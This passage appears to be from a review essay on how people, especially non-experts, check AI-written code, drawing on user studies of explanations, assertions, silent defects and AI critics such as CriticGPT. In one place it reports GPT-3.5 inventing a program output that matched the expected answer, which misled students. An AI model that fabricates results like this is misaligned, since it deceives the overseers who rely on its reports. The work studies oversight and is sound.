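In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. Confidence rose more than accuracy did on both tasks.

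### When a check is worth making

None of these papers reduces the choice to a formula. A simple one, new here, is that an overseer should check an output when

*pqL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is faulty, *q* is the chance that the check would find the fault, *L* is the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking (not the acceptance threshold, which has the same letter). Accepting without a check loses *pL* on average. Checking costs *c*, and the faults it misses still lose *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The check therefore saves *pqL* − *c*.

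Suppose 10% of the shop's scripts are faulty and each fault costs $500. Reading a script's code would take $20 of the manager's time and find only 10% of faults. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.1 × $500 = $5, so the manager is right to skip this check. Recomputing the average for four customers by hand would take $5 of the manager's time and might find 60% of faults. The expected saving would then be $30, so the manager should do this check.

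Now suppose a reassuring explanation leads the manager to think that only 2% of scripts are faulty, when the true figure is still 10%. The hand calculation then seems worth $6, barely more than it costs, so the manager would skip it on a slightly busier afternoon. Each skipped check loses the shop $25 on average. An explanation that works as a cue can therefore discourage checking even in someone who weighs costs and benefits sensibly.

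A useful explanation changes *q* or *c* instead. If the tool set out the four customers' figures ready to add up, the check might cost $1, and it would be worth making even for a manager who believed the 2%. If the tool really had improved, and fewer than about 1.7% of its scripts were faulty, skipping the $5 check would be right.

The maze experiments fit the same pattern. Highlighting the path lowered *c*, writing it out in words kept *c* high, and the larger bonus raised *L*. But the formula describes what people should do, and they may not know the values it needs. When defects are silent, overseers cannot see how often the tool fails or how often a check misses a fault, so they may have little except the explanation to help them guess *p*.

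The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a check leads the overseer to reject a share *r* of correct scripts, and each such rejection causes a loss of *F*, the check is worth making only when *pqL* − (1 − *p*)*rF* > *c*. Slips in the manager's arithmetic are probably rare and quick to correct. A non-expert who tries to read the code might wrongly reject much of it, which would make that check even less worthwhile.

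### Four predictions

An explanation can work as a cue or as a means of checking. Both possibilities lead to predictions that researchers can test by giving people a mixture of correct and faulty code.

1. Text that only argues for the code will raise acceptance of both correct and faulty code, with little change in d′. A clear rise in d′ among people who can't check the argument would count against this.
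2. Evidence that people can check will raise d′ compared with showing them the result alone. Overall acceptance could go up or down, depending on how much of the code is faulty.
3. The benefit of evidence will shrink as expertise falls, unless the evidence uses knowledge that the overseer has. A list of the program's internal variables should help programmers much more than shop managers, while a table of customers' spending should help both about equally.
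4. Confidence will rise with either kind of explanation, even when people's judgement has not improved. Asking overseers how sure they feel will therefore not reveal whether they have checked anything.

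## What people without expertise detect when code is explained to them

A shop manager can check a table of customers' spending but may lack the knowledge to check other parts of a coding tool's work. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on which kind of knowledge is missing.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

A non-expert overseer can lack knowledge of programming, of the method the code uses (statistics or accounting, for example), or of the subject the code is about, and each kind of knowledge lets an overseer detect different faults.

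| Knowledge of | A fault it can reveal | Would a faithful description expose the fault to someone without that knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The code stops one row before the end of the table | Only if it describes what the code does, and not just the plan behind it |
| Method | To explain growth over several weeks, the analysis compares sales with the same week's advertising | It states the choice, but the reader may not know that the choice is a mistake |
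| Subject | A plan to raise sales involves changing how often a competitor's adverts appear | It states the choice, but someone new to marketing might not object |

The last two faults come from a study by Virk and Liu, whose participants worked in marketing and sales. People in those jobs have the third kind of knowledge but usually lack the other two, while a newly hired programmer may have the first two but lack the third. Any careful reader could notice some faults without special knowledge. In the same study, for example, an AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000.

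A good explanation can sometimes describe a programming fault in terms that non-experts can assess from knowledge of their own field. For example, a shop manager who reads that the code "leaves out customers with no purchases" can judge whether it should. Faults of method are harder to explain this way. The manager may understand a description of how the tool tested a forecast and still be unable to tell whether the test was adequate.

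Sato (2026) also makes the point in *Repair as Representational Work* that an explanation requires someone able to read it. Sato collected 18 public accounts of people building software with AI. One beginner rebuilt a project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. In another case, a reviewer made two suggestions. The user carried out the one that could be given directly to the tool as an instruction and abandoned the one that required a judgement first. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that a correct explanation can still be no use to the person who receives it.

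### Marketing professionals looking for flaws

Virk and Liu tested ten marketing and sales professionals who knew the subject but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant received eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a made-up TV company. An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, had written and run the code for these analyses, then described its methods and results. Participants saw only the descriptions.

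The conditions favored the participants. Virk and Liu checked every description and corrected any that were unfaithful to the code, incomplete or hard to read. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

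Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were each noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some of those that Virk and Liu called safety-critical, meaning that missing them could lead directly to a bad decision. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because about 72% of the flaws participants identified involved technical content, so they could engage with that content to some extent. They also missed problems that their own jobs should have taught them to notice. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without accounting for holidays. When the AI looked for ways to maximise sales, it left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and no participant remarked on it.

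Participants were better at noticing errors in the description than omissions. For instance, nobody named the extra variables that the AI should have added to its sales data. The shop manager also has to notice an omission, because the explanation doesn't mention the customers who bought nothing. Someone who knows about holidays or such customers still has to think of them without being prompted by the explanation.

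Some of the criticisms were mistaken. Analysts usually fit a forecast to most of the data and keep a smaller part for testing it, but one participant thought the test should get the larger share. Mistakes like this would lead people to reject good work. Virk and Liu could not measure how often that happens, or calculate d′, because every analysis contained at least one flaw.

A second survey tested whether people missed decisions because the text made them hard to find or because they couldn't think of an alternative. Eighteen new participants each judged four analyses laid out in clear steps and four that also listed two alternatives for every step. The clearest result was for the AI that tested a single price.

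| How the analysis appeared | People who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Clear steps probably made it easier to see that the AI had not done what it was asked. The alternatives were mostly technical and may have distracted people from a simple fault. But a gap as large as 8 of 9 versus 5 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the second survey used newly generated analyses, so the layout was not the only difference. This was also the only flaw for which clear steps made a substantial difference. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder.

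They conclude that business professionals can't reliably verify such analyses on their own. That seems right for these analyses, but the study can't show whether the explanations helped, because nobody judged the results without an explanation. Llama-3.1-70B is also an old model. A current one would probably not make a mistake as obvious as testing one price, but the mistakes it does make may be harder to spot.

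Everyday conditions are also worse in some respects. Most people who ask for an analysis want an answer and aren't looking for flaws as these participants were, and usually nobody has corrected the explanation before they read it. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 on AI help with understanding code, and reports that the explanations were often inaccurate or unclear.

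### Programmers judging AI-written rules

Even programming knowledge didn't make people good judges of AI-written assertions in an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states a rule about a program's result and raises an error if the result breaks the rule. Some researchers hope that people could review a few AI-written assertions instead of a whole program, which would work only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

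The experiment had 86 participants who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions, some correct and some incorrect, shown alongside the program and a description of what it should do. Some assertions had a plain-language comment and others did not.

One program took two lists and returned the items they shared, sorted and without repeats. The correct assertion checked that every returned item was in both lists and that the result was sorted with no repeats. The incorrect one looked just as plausible, but it rebuilt the answer from the first list and kept any repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the program correctly returns a single 1, but the incorrect assertion requires two and so raises an error. Of the people who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised that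 it was wrong.

The comments came in four types, which for this program's correct assertion read roughly as follows.

| Type of comment | What it described |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned item is in both lists, and the result is sorted with no repeats |
| Over-specified | The same, except that each item must also appear exactly once in each list |
| Under-specified | Every returned item is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
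| Incorrect | The result contains all the items that the two lists share |

This was the most lopsided case. Overall, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted the other 51.0%. Putting these pooled rates into the formula gives

d′ = *z*(0.739) − *z*(0.510) = 0.640 − 0.025 ≈ 0.62

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who checked an AI's answers against a news article had a d′ of about 2. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to lower d′ a little, but these programmers still discriminated poorly. They didn't seem to know it, since their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Their programming experience did not predict their accuracy.

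Kaufman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that comments would help, but they detected no overall benefit, even from exact comments. Exact comments also slowed checking, from about 94 seconds per assertion with no comment to about 114 seconds. However, the experiment produced only about 720 judgements across five conditions, so it could have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

The odds of a correct judgement were about 0.58 times as high with under-specified comments as with exact ones. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, though that difference could be due to chance. Under-specified comments raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The shop manager's explanation is under-specified in much the same way.

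Ten other developers thought aloud while judging five of the programs' assertions. They often compared the assertion with the program's description one requirement at a time. This helped them notice, for example, that a requirement about whole numbers was missing. The assertions that allowed this comparison were generally easier to judge. Developers who used intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

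This experiment provides only limited evidence about people who can't program. Someone who can't read an assertion is unlikely to judge it better than these programmers did, so the results give some idea of the best performance to expect from non-programmers shown the same material. They are weaker evidence of how much an explanation would help. Programmers can get the meaning from the assertion itself, which makes the comment partly redundant. Non-experts have to rely on the comment, so they might gain more from a good one and be harmed more by a bad one. Judging a rule that must hold for every possible input is also an unusual task, and in some ways harder than judging whether this month's average is right.

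### Beginners who saw what they expected

Beginning programmers are closer to non-expert overseers. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 32 students who had completed one introductory course. In each of five tasks, students read a description of what a program should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read AI-written code for the same problem and predicted what it would actually output for those inputs. Half the programs were faulty.

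Students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Even when they understood the description, they got the program wrong 58% of the time. Many didn't recognise Python features that professionals use routinely, such as a shorthand for reversing a word. Comments in the code made no clear difference, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

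One faulty program was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, but it reversed the words again at the end. A student who assumes that the program works will wrongly predict the intended output. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work as described. Zi and colleagues had explicitly reminded the students that it might contain bugs.

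So the students sometimes answered from the description instead of the code. This would also help explain why they did significantly worse on faulty programs, since the description gives the right prediction only when the program is correct. Non-expert overseers are more prone to this mistake because they can't read the code. If the tool's explanation repeats the request in slightly different words, as "totals each customer's purchases and averages them" does, they will mistake what the program was meant to do for what it does.

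Beginners do much better once something else has shown them that the code has a fault. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave AI-written code to 917 students in a first programming course, and inserted small bugs into code that would otherwise have passed its tests. They warned the students to expect mistakes, and the platform showed which tests had failed. Students often fixed the inserted bugs by editing the code directly, and were more likely to succeed on their next attempt than when the fault came from their own unclear request. Without a warning or a failed test, people have to notice a bug themselves before they can fix it.

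### Explanations that did help

Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) provide the best evidence for plain-language explanations in *IntelliExplain*. They asked 20 undergraduates to fix ten database queries and ten Python programs by talking to an AI model, GPT-3.5. The queries were in SQL, a language for retrieving data, which 18 of the students had never used. Nearly all had taken an introductory Python course. Half the students used an ordinary chat, and half used the IntelliExplain system, which explained the code, showed the result of running it and asked what was wrong.

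For Python, the explanation was a short description in plain language. For SQL, the model turned the query it had written back into a question. In one case, the original question was how many different left-handed players had won matches at a tennis championship. The restated question included the condition that "their opponents were not left-handed". A person who knows no SQL can see that this condition was not in the original question.

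| | Ordinary chat | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries fixed | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| Python programs fixed | 26.4% | 51.8% |
| Average time per database query | 148 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per Python program | 181 seconds | 153 seconds |

Students who used IntelliExplain were about twice as successful and faster, and their suggested corrections were more often accurate. The evidence is stronger for Python than for SQL. With only ten people in each group, the SQL difference would miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test.

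The study compared IntelliExplain with an ordinary chat that also explained code when asked. In over 85% of conversations, students using the ordinary chat asked for a line-by-line explanation and got one. Half of these students later said the explanations were too long or complex. Some also asked the model to step through what the code would do, and GPT-3.5 sometimes misled them by making up a final result that matched the expected answer. IntelliExplain ran the code and displayed the real result, which may explain part of its advantage.

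Students used the explanations differently in the two tasks. For Python, they had test cases with the right answers, and seven of the ten looked at the results first and turned to the explanation when something had failed. The explanation helped them locate a fault that the tests had already revealed. For SQL, they had sample data but no right answer to compare with, so they had to rely more on the explanation to detect faults. In this task, which is closer to the shop manager's position, most of the queries remained unfixed.

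Students could not have found the error from many of the explanations. Yan and colleagues checked the first explanation for each of the 20 problems. All 20 described the code accurately, but only 5 of the 10 SQL explanations and 7 of the 10 Python ones showed the error. A larger check gave similar proportions, about 52% for SQL and 67% for Python. An accurate explanation can therefore be useless for finding a particular error simply because it is short.

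The faults that remained with a better model, GPT-4, were not easy to fix. GPT-4 solved 5 of the 20 problems without help, so the researchers replaced those with others that it got wrong. The one person who tried this version fixed 30% of the queries and 50% of the programs.

Related systems for database queries break the explanation into steps. *STEPS*, the system in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), lets people correct a query by editing the explanation of the faulty step. People did better with it than with three rival tools, but worse than a simulated user who always found the faulty step and described the correction perfectly. *SQLucid* (2024) added visual links and intermediate results to a plain-text explanation. These additions mainly saved time. People completed 6.4 of 8 tasks instead of 4.9, while the accuracy of the tasks they completed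 rose only from 81.6% to 84.3%.

### Comparisons with no explanation

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people, including nine SQL novices, to repair faulty database queries with and without explanations. People repaired 56% of the queries when they had step-by-step explanations and intermediate results, and 55% when they had only the query and its result. A chatbot or a diagram of the query made no significant difference either.

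This seems to contradict the IntelliExplain result, but Ning and colleagues' comparison is weaker than it looks. They counted a task as done without an explanation if the person had one available but didn't use it. Experienced users used the explanations on 53% of the queries that came with them, and novices on 86%. The group without explanations therefore included more tasks done by experienced users, which probably raised its score. People also had to make many of the repairs in SQL, and they said the explanations were more useful for finding errors than for fixing them, so a novice could have found the error and still failed the task.

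*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in professional-style code review with 34 people with programming backgrounds and nine real proposals to change a Python project. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change, either with no explanation, with review comments, or with comments and detailed notes on the relevant lines. People trusted and agreed with the AI least when it gave no explanation. Trust was highest with both comments and notes, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreement was highest with comments alone, at 89.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail may lead people to question the AI more. Higher agreement doesn't show that people judged the changes more accurately.

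Explanations can also fail because people don't read them. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, largely ignored its plain-language summaries and its instructions for fixing errors. The amount of code intimidated near-novices and made them doubt that the AI had succeeded. Such doubt could lead them to reject code for a reason that has little to do with whether it is correct.

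### How the four predictions fare

The first prediction was that text which only argues for the code would raise acceptance of both correct and faulty code. The greater agreement that Gao and colleagues found is consistent with this. If the comments in the assertion experiment had made programmers more likely to accept assertions, accuracy would have risen on correct assertions and fallen on incorrect ones, but Kaufman and colleagues detected no such pattern. However, those comments described the assertions and did not argue for them, so the prediction remains largely untested on code.

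The second was that evidence people can check would improve discrimination. The gains with IntelliExplain suggest this, and they can't come from suspicion alone, because a student who rejected everything would still have to say what was wrong. But every program started out faulty, so nobody knows whether the students who became better at finding faults would also have rejected more correct programs.

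The third prediction, that evidence helps non-experts only if it uses knowledge they have, fits the evidence best. The restated tennis question helped because it used ordinary language, while technical alternatives often did little for marketers. But the prediction is incomplete, because some marketers forgot about holidays. An explanation must also bring the relevant knowledge to mind. "This analysis does not consider holidays" would probably have worked better than an accurate account of what the analysis did consider.

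The fourth claim, that explanations raise confidence without necessarily improving judgement, has some evidence from studies with programmers. Under-specified comments made them more confident but no more accurate. Virk and Liu did not report how confident their participants felt, so the evidence for non-programmers still comes from tasks other than code.

None of these experiments gave non-programmers a mix of correct and faulty code, with explanations for some people and only the output for others. Such an experiment needn't be large. With 50 people in each group, each judging four correct and four faulty scripts, researchers would have a roughly 75% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ between the groups, if each person's judgements are largely independent.

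## Why checking a coding agent's work often misses the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment when they gave people a mixture of correct and faulty code from a coding agent. But the participants could all program a little, and the researchers did not vary the agent's explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations help. It does show how people check an agent's work and where those checks fail.

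### Being active, feeling thorough and finding the fault

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some described long sessions in which they kept prompting and approving but hardly thought about the content. One said a whole conversation could consist of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". The researchers therefore separately measured what people visibly did to check the code, how thorough and confident they felt, and whether they found and fixed the fault.

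The 36 participants ranged from beginners who could write simple Python scripts to advanced programmers. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to get the code to pass automatic checks, which they were told covered only basic functionality.

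One participant left no usable result for a silent-defect task, which leaves 71 cases. The table shows how far people got in each.

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| The person did more than run the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| The person examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| This produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
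| The person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, so they resolved 28 of the 71 (39%).

The most common failure by far was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In 23 cases, people only reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In five other cases, people tested a sensible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

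After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. Practice may account for some of this improvement, and the feedback probably helped too.

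### A sensible test that misses the refund

In the billing task, the faulty program handled approved and cancelled charges correctly but ignored a gym member's refunds instead of subtracting them. Suppose a participant tests it against answers worked out by hand. The amounts here are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
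| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The second test is a good one because it comes from the written requirements and covers a case that a careless programmer could easily get wrong. The faulty program still passes it, because only a test with a refund can expose the fault. Someone who ran the first two tests could reasonably think they had been thorough and still hand over a program that overcharges people.

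The other silent defects worked the same way.

| What the program did | Silent defect | An example that exposes it | Resolved | Average minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalled a member's charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |
| Merged duplicate class labels | Kept "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate labels | The same label in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
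| Ordered a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
| Reported the status of machines | Kept the first listed reading, not the latest | Two readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Listed who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | Someone who attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Merged overlapping room bookings | Also merged back-to-back classes | A class that starts just as another ends | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |

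People can understand the examples in the third column without reading code. A gym receptionist would know that two back-to-back classes are separate and could test that case in a minute, but the hard part is thinking to test it. Programmers have probably learned from experience that boundaries, duplicates and unsorted lists cause trouble, while a receptionist has no particular reason to suspect them.

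### Skill and confidence

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, with beginners resolving 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, compared with 23 intermediate programmers, so the beginners' figure is based on about a dozen cases. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

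A non-expert overseer would presumably be worse than the beginners at finding faults by reading. It is less clear that they would also be worse at inventing examples that reveal faults, because knowledge of the subject might partly make up for their lack of programming skill. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this.

People's confidence gave almost no warning that a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably lower their confidence in the second round.

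People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative. The sixteen people who resolved one of their two silent defects and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings, so a company couldn't use the ratings to identify careful staff. People also gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

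The scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues show a similar gap. Their confidence in evaluating an AI tool's code had no reliable relation to which checks they reported, or how many. It was modestly related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. Their confidence that they had checked the code properly may therefore partly reflect trust in the tool.

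### After a visible failure

Interviewees said that an obvious mistake could make them pay more attention, and the experiment suggests that the effect may be brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

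Another reason for caution is that fading alertness alone would not explain a rate as low as 9%. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people resolved 14 of 36 (39%). If a visible failure made people more alert and the alertness then wore off, their rate should have fallen back to about 39%. The 9% figure is probably partly due to chance, or to who those six people were.

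Dissanayake and colleagues compare the drop to complacency. That fits the drop itself, and perhaps the six cases in which people ran only the required checks, but it fits the other results less well. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. These participants had no other task, and in most cases they were actively checking. They missed faults mainly because they looked in the wrong place, and telling them to pay more attention would not have shown them where to look.

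### Once people know there is a fault

In one course, Pădurean and colleagues inserted bugs into working code, and students learned from failed tests that something was wrong. A typical bug made a program count every negative number twice.

When the first faulty code in a session contained an inserted bug, 90% of students' next attempts succeeded, compared with 51% when the fault came from the student's own request. Among students who responded by editing the code themselves, the success rate was 92% for inserted bugs and 63% for faults that came from their requests. Half of the edits to inserted bugs changed four characters or fewer.

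The comparison is biased in favour of the inserted bugs, because the rest of the code already worked and there was less to repair. The study also had no group that received ordinary AI code, so it can't show whether the exercise made students better at noticing faults later. But it shows that beginners can often repair a small fault once they know it exists. Among the more experienced participants in the silent-defect experiment, most who recognised a defect went on to fix it.

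### What novices notice

*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examines what novices object to when no test has failed. For ten weeks, 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept journals of their work with AI tools. The course focused on requirements and design, and students built prototypes with tools that need little conventional programming.

The students rated 82.2% of 962 AI responses as perfect and reported major errors in only five. They described intervening 172 times, usually by changing the output themselves or rewording the request. In 74.4% of these cases, the output didn't suit the job, for example because it was too generic or went beyond the project's scope. Only 16.9% involved something incorrect, and students identified a specific error in just 12 cases.

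This could be because novices find it easier to judge whether an output serves its purpose than whether it is right, or because the outputs were mostly right. The journals can't separate these explanations, because nobody independently checked the responses that students called perfect. Students may also have chosen "perfect" to avoid writing the extra account required for any lower rating.

When a student noticed minor flaws in a response, their confidence in judging it was 0.43 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when the same student noticed none. A person who misses a silent defect has also noticed nothing wrong, so they would also feel more confident in their judgement.

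### Shortcuts among experienced developers

Professional developers know much more about what can go wrong, but they have more code to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. These developers set limits for an agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They seldom watched it while it worked. When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

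- treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know

Each shortcut can miss a silent defect. Treating the plan as the result is similar to the mistake of the beginners who predicted a program's output from its description instead of its code. Running the available tests doesn't reveal a silent defect, which by definition passes them. Skimming catches only faults that look odd, and code that ignores a refund looks normal.

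Professional developers occasionally compromise by trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer who had shipped a feature in the programming language Go said, "I did not know Go a month ago," but had still read every line and could at least judge whether it looked like sensible code. All code is unfamiliar to non-expert overseers, so they make this compromise routinely.

Some of the work that prevents faults comes long before the final check. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they did it. The researchers adapted an older model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots into one with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, instructing the agent again, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. When they applied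 this model to public discussions among developers, they found that some developers concentrated their effort on planning so that they would have less work later.

Non-experts can probably contribute most during planning. If a shop manager asks for the average "including customers who bought nothing", the script is less likely to leave those customers out, and the manager knows which case to test once it is written. The manager still has to run that test, because the code may not follow even a good plan.

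Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 51% said problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write.

The survey also asked about actions that agents request permission for while they work, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. These actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

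Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report taking more care. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so they don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they give little reason to expect that a general warning would make non-experts careful.

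### Light checking of low-stakes work

Much of this may be reasonable. Close review takes time, most code matters little, and an agent that people had to check line by line would save them very little. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect. One participant in the silent-defect experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they didn't seem worth more effort.

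Light checking is not in itself misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because a brief check may be enough for something unimportant. The 43 unresolved defects therefore don't prove misuse, since nobody lost money when a participant missed one. A third of the agent's programs contained a silent defect by design, so that proportion doesn't show how often a real tool fails.

The reply fits people who knowingly take a small risk. Someone who chose to check lightly would be expected to say that the program might well have a fault, but in most of the unresolved cases people were confident that it met every requirement. They seem to have believed that their check had shown this. They had probably overestimated the check's chance of finding a fault, which partly determines whether a check is worth making. They could make the same mistake when the stakes are high.

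Developers also report light checking when they work on high-stakes systems. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving requests without close review more often than the other developers did. Wu and colleagues did not ask which parts of the systems these approvals concerned, so some may have involved harmless parts.

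The reply also depends on the assumption that better checking must take longer. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they resolved (10.8 minutes) as on those they missed (5.8), but the longer time includes fixing the fault. Of the six tasks, the billing program had the highest success rate and took the least time. Participants spent over two minutes longer on the room bookings task, and only one participant resolved its defect.

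A manager who spends only one minute checking a script for a draft report may be relying on it sensibly. Testing the script on a customer who bought nothing could well expose the fault in that time. Rerunning the tool's own example would teach the manager almost nothing, and they would do better to skip that check and treat the figure as unchecked.

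## Critiques, tests and worked examples in place of explanations

A coding tool could come up with that test for the manager, run the script on a customer who bought nothing, and show the result. It could also use a second AI model to look for faults, mark the code most likely to be wrong, or make people think before they accept anything. These aids don't give people reasons to believe the output is right, so they should be less likely than an ordinary explanation to make people accept everything. They can help people tell correct code from incorrect code only if those people know enough to use them.

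### AI critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It quotes passages of a program and comments on what may be wrong with each. In one example, a user wanted a function that would open only files inside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checked only how the file's path began, and CriticGPT's comment was that a file in a folder with a similar name could pass the check.

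To create training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques like those they rated highly. Because the contractors already knew about the bug, they could tell whether a critique included it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors reviewing code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. When ChatGPT had made the errors itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

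The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than the human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

CriticGPT's results are a poor guide to how many bugs a critic would catch today, because models have become far better at writing code and at finding faults in it. The trade-off between missing real bugs and reporting invented ones is more likely to last, because any critic needs some threshold for reporting a suspected bug.

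McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques, not whether people accepted the right code. Their most relevant evidence comes from ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic raised a problem, reviewers who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had found a problem. Nobody had established which answers were really flawed, so the reviewers who read critiques may have judged better or may only have become more suspicious.

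### When a non-expert reads an invented bug

The contractors could recognise and delete false comments, but a shop manager gets them unfiltered.

CriticGPT quoted four passages per critique on average. Suppose a critic makes four comments on every script, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a serious bug that isn't there. If the comments are independent, about 34% of correct scripts (1 − 0.9⁴) will get at least one false report. If a manager sends all of these back, the coding tool may break some of them while trying to fix them. After this happens a few times, the manager may stop reading critiques, as operators do with alarms that are usually false. That would be disuse if the critic still catches faults worth catching.

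Some comments are within the manager's reach. "This leaves out customers who bought nothing. Should they count?" takes no programming to answer.

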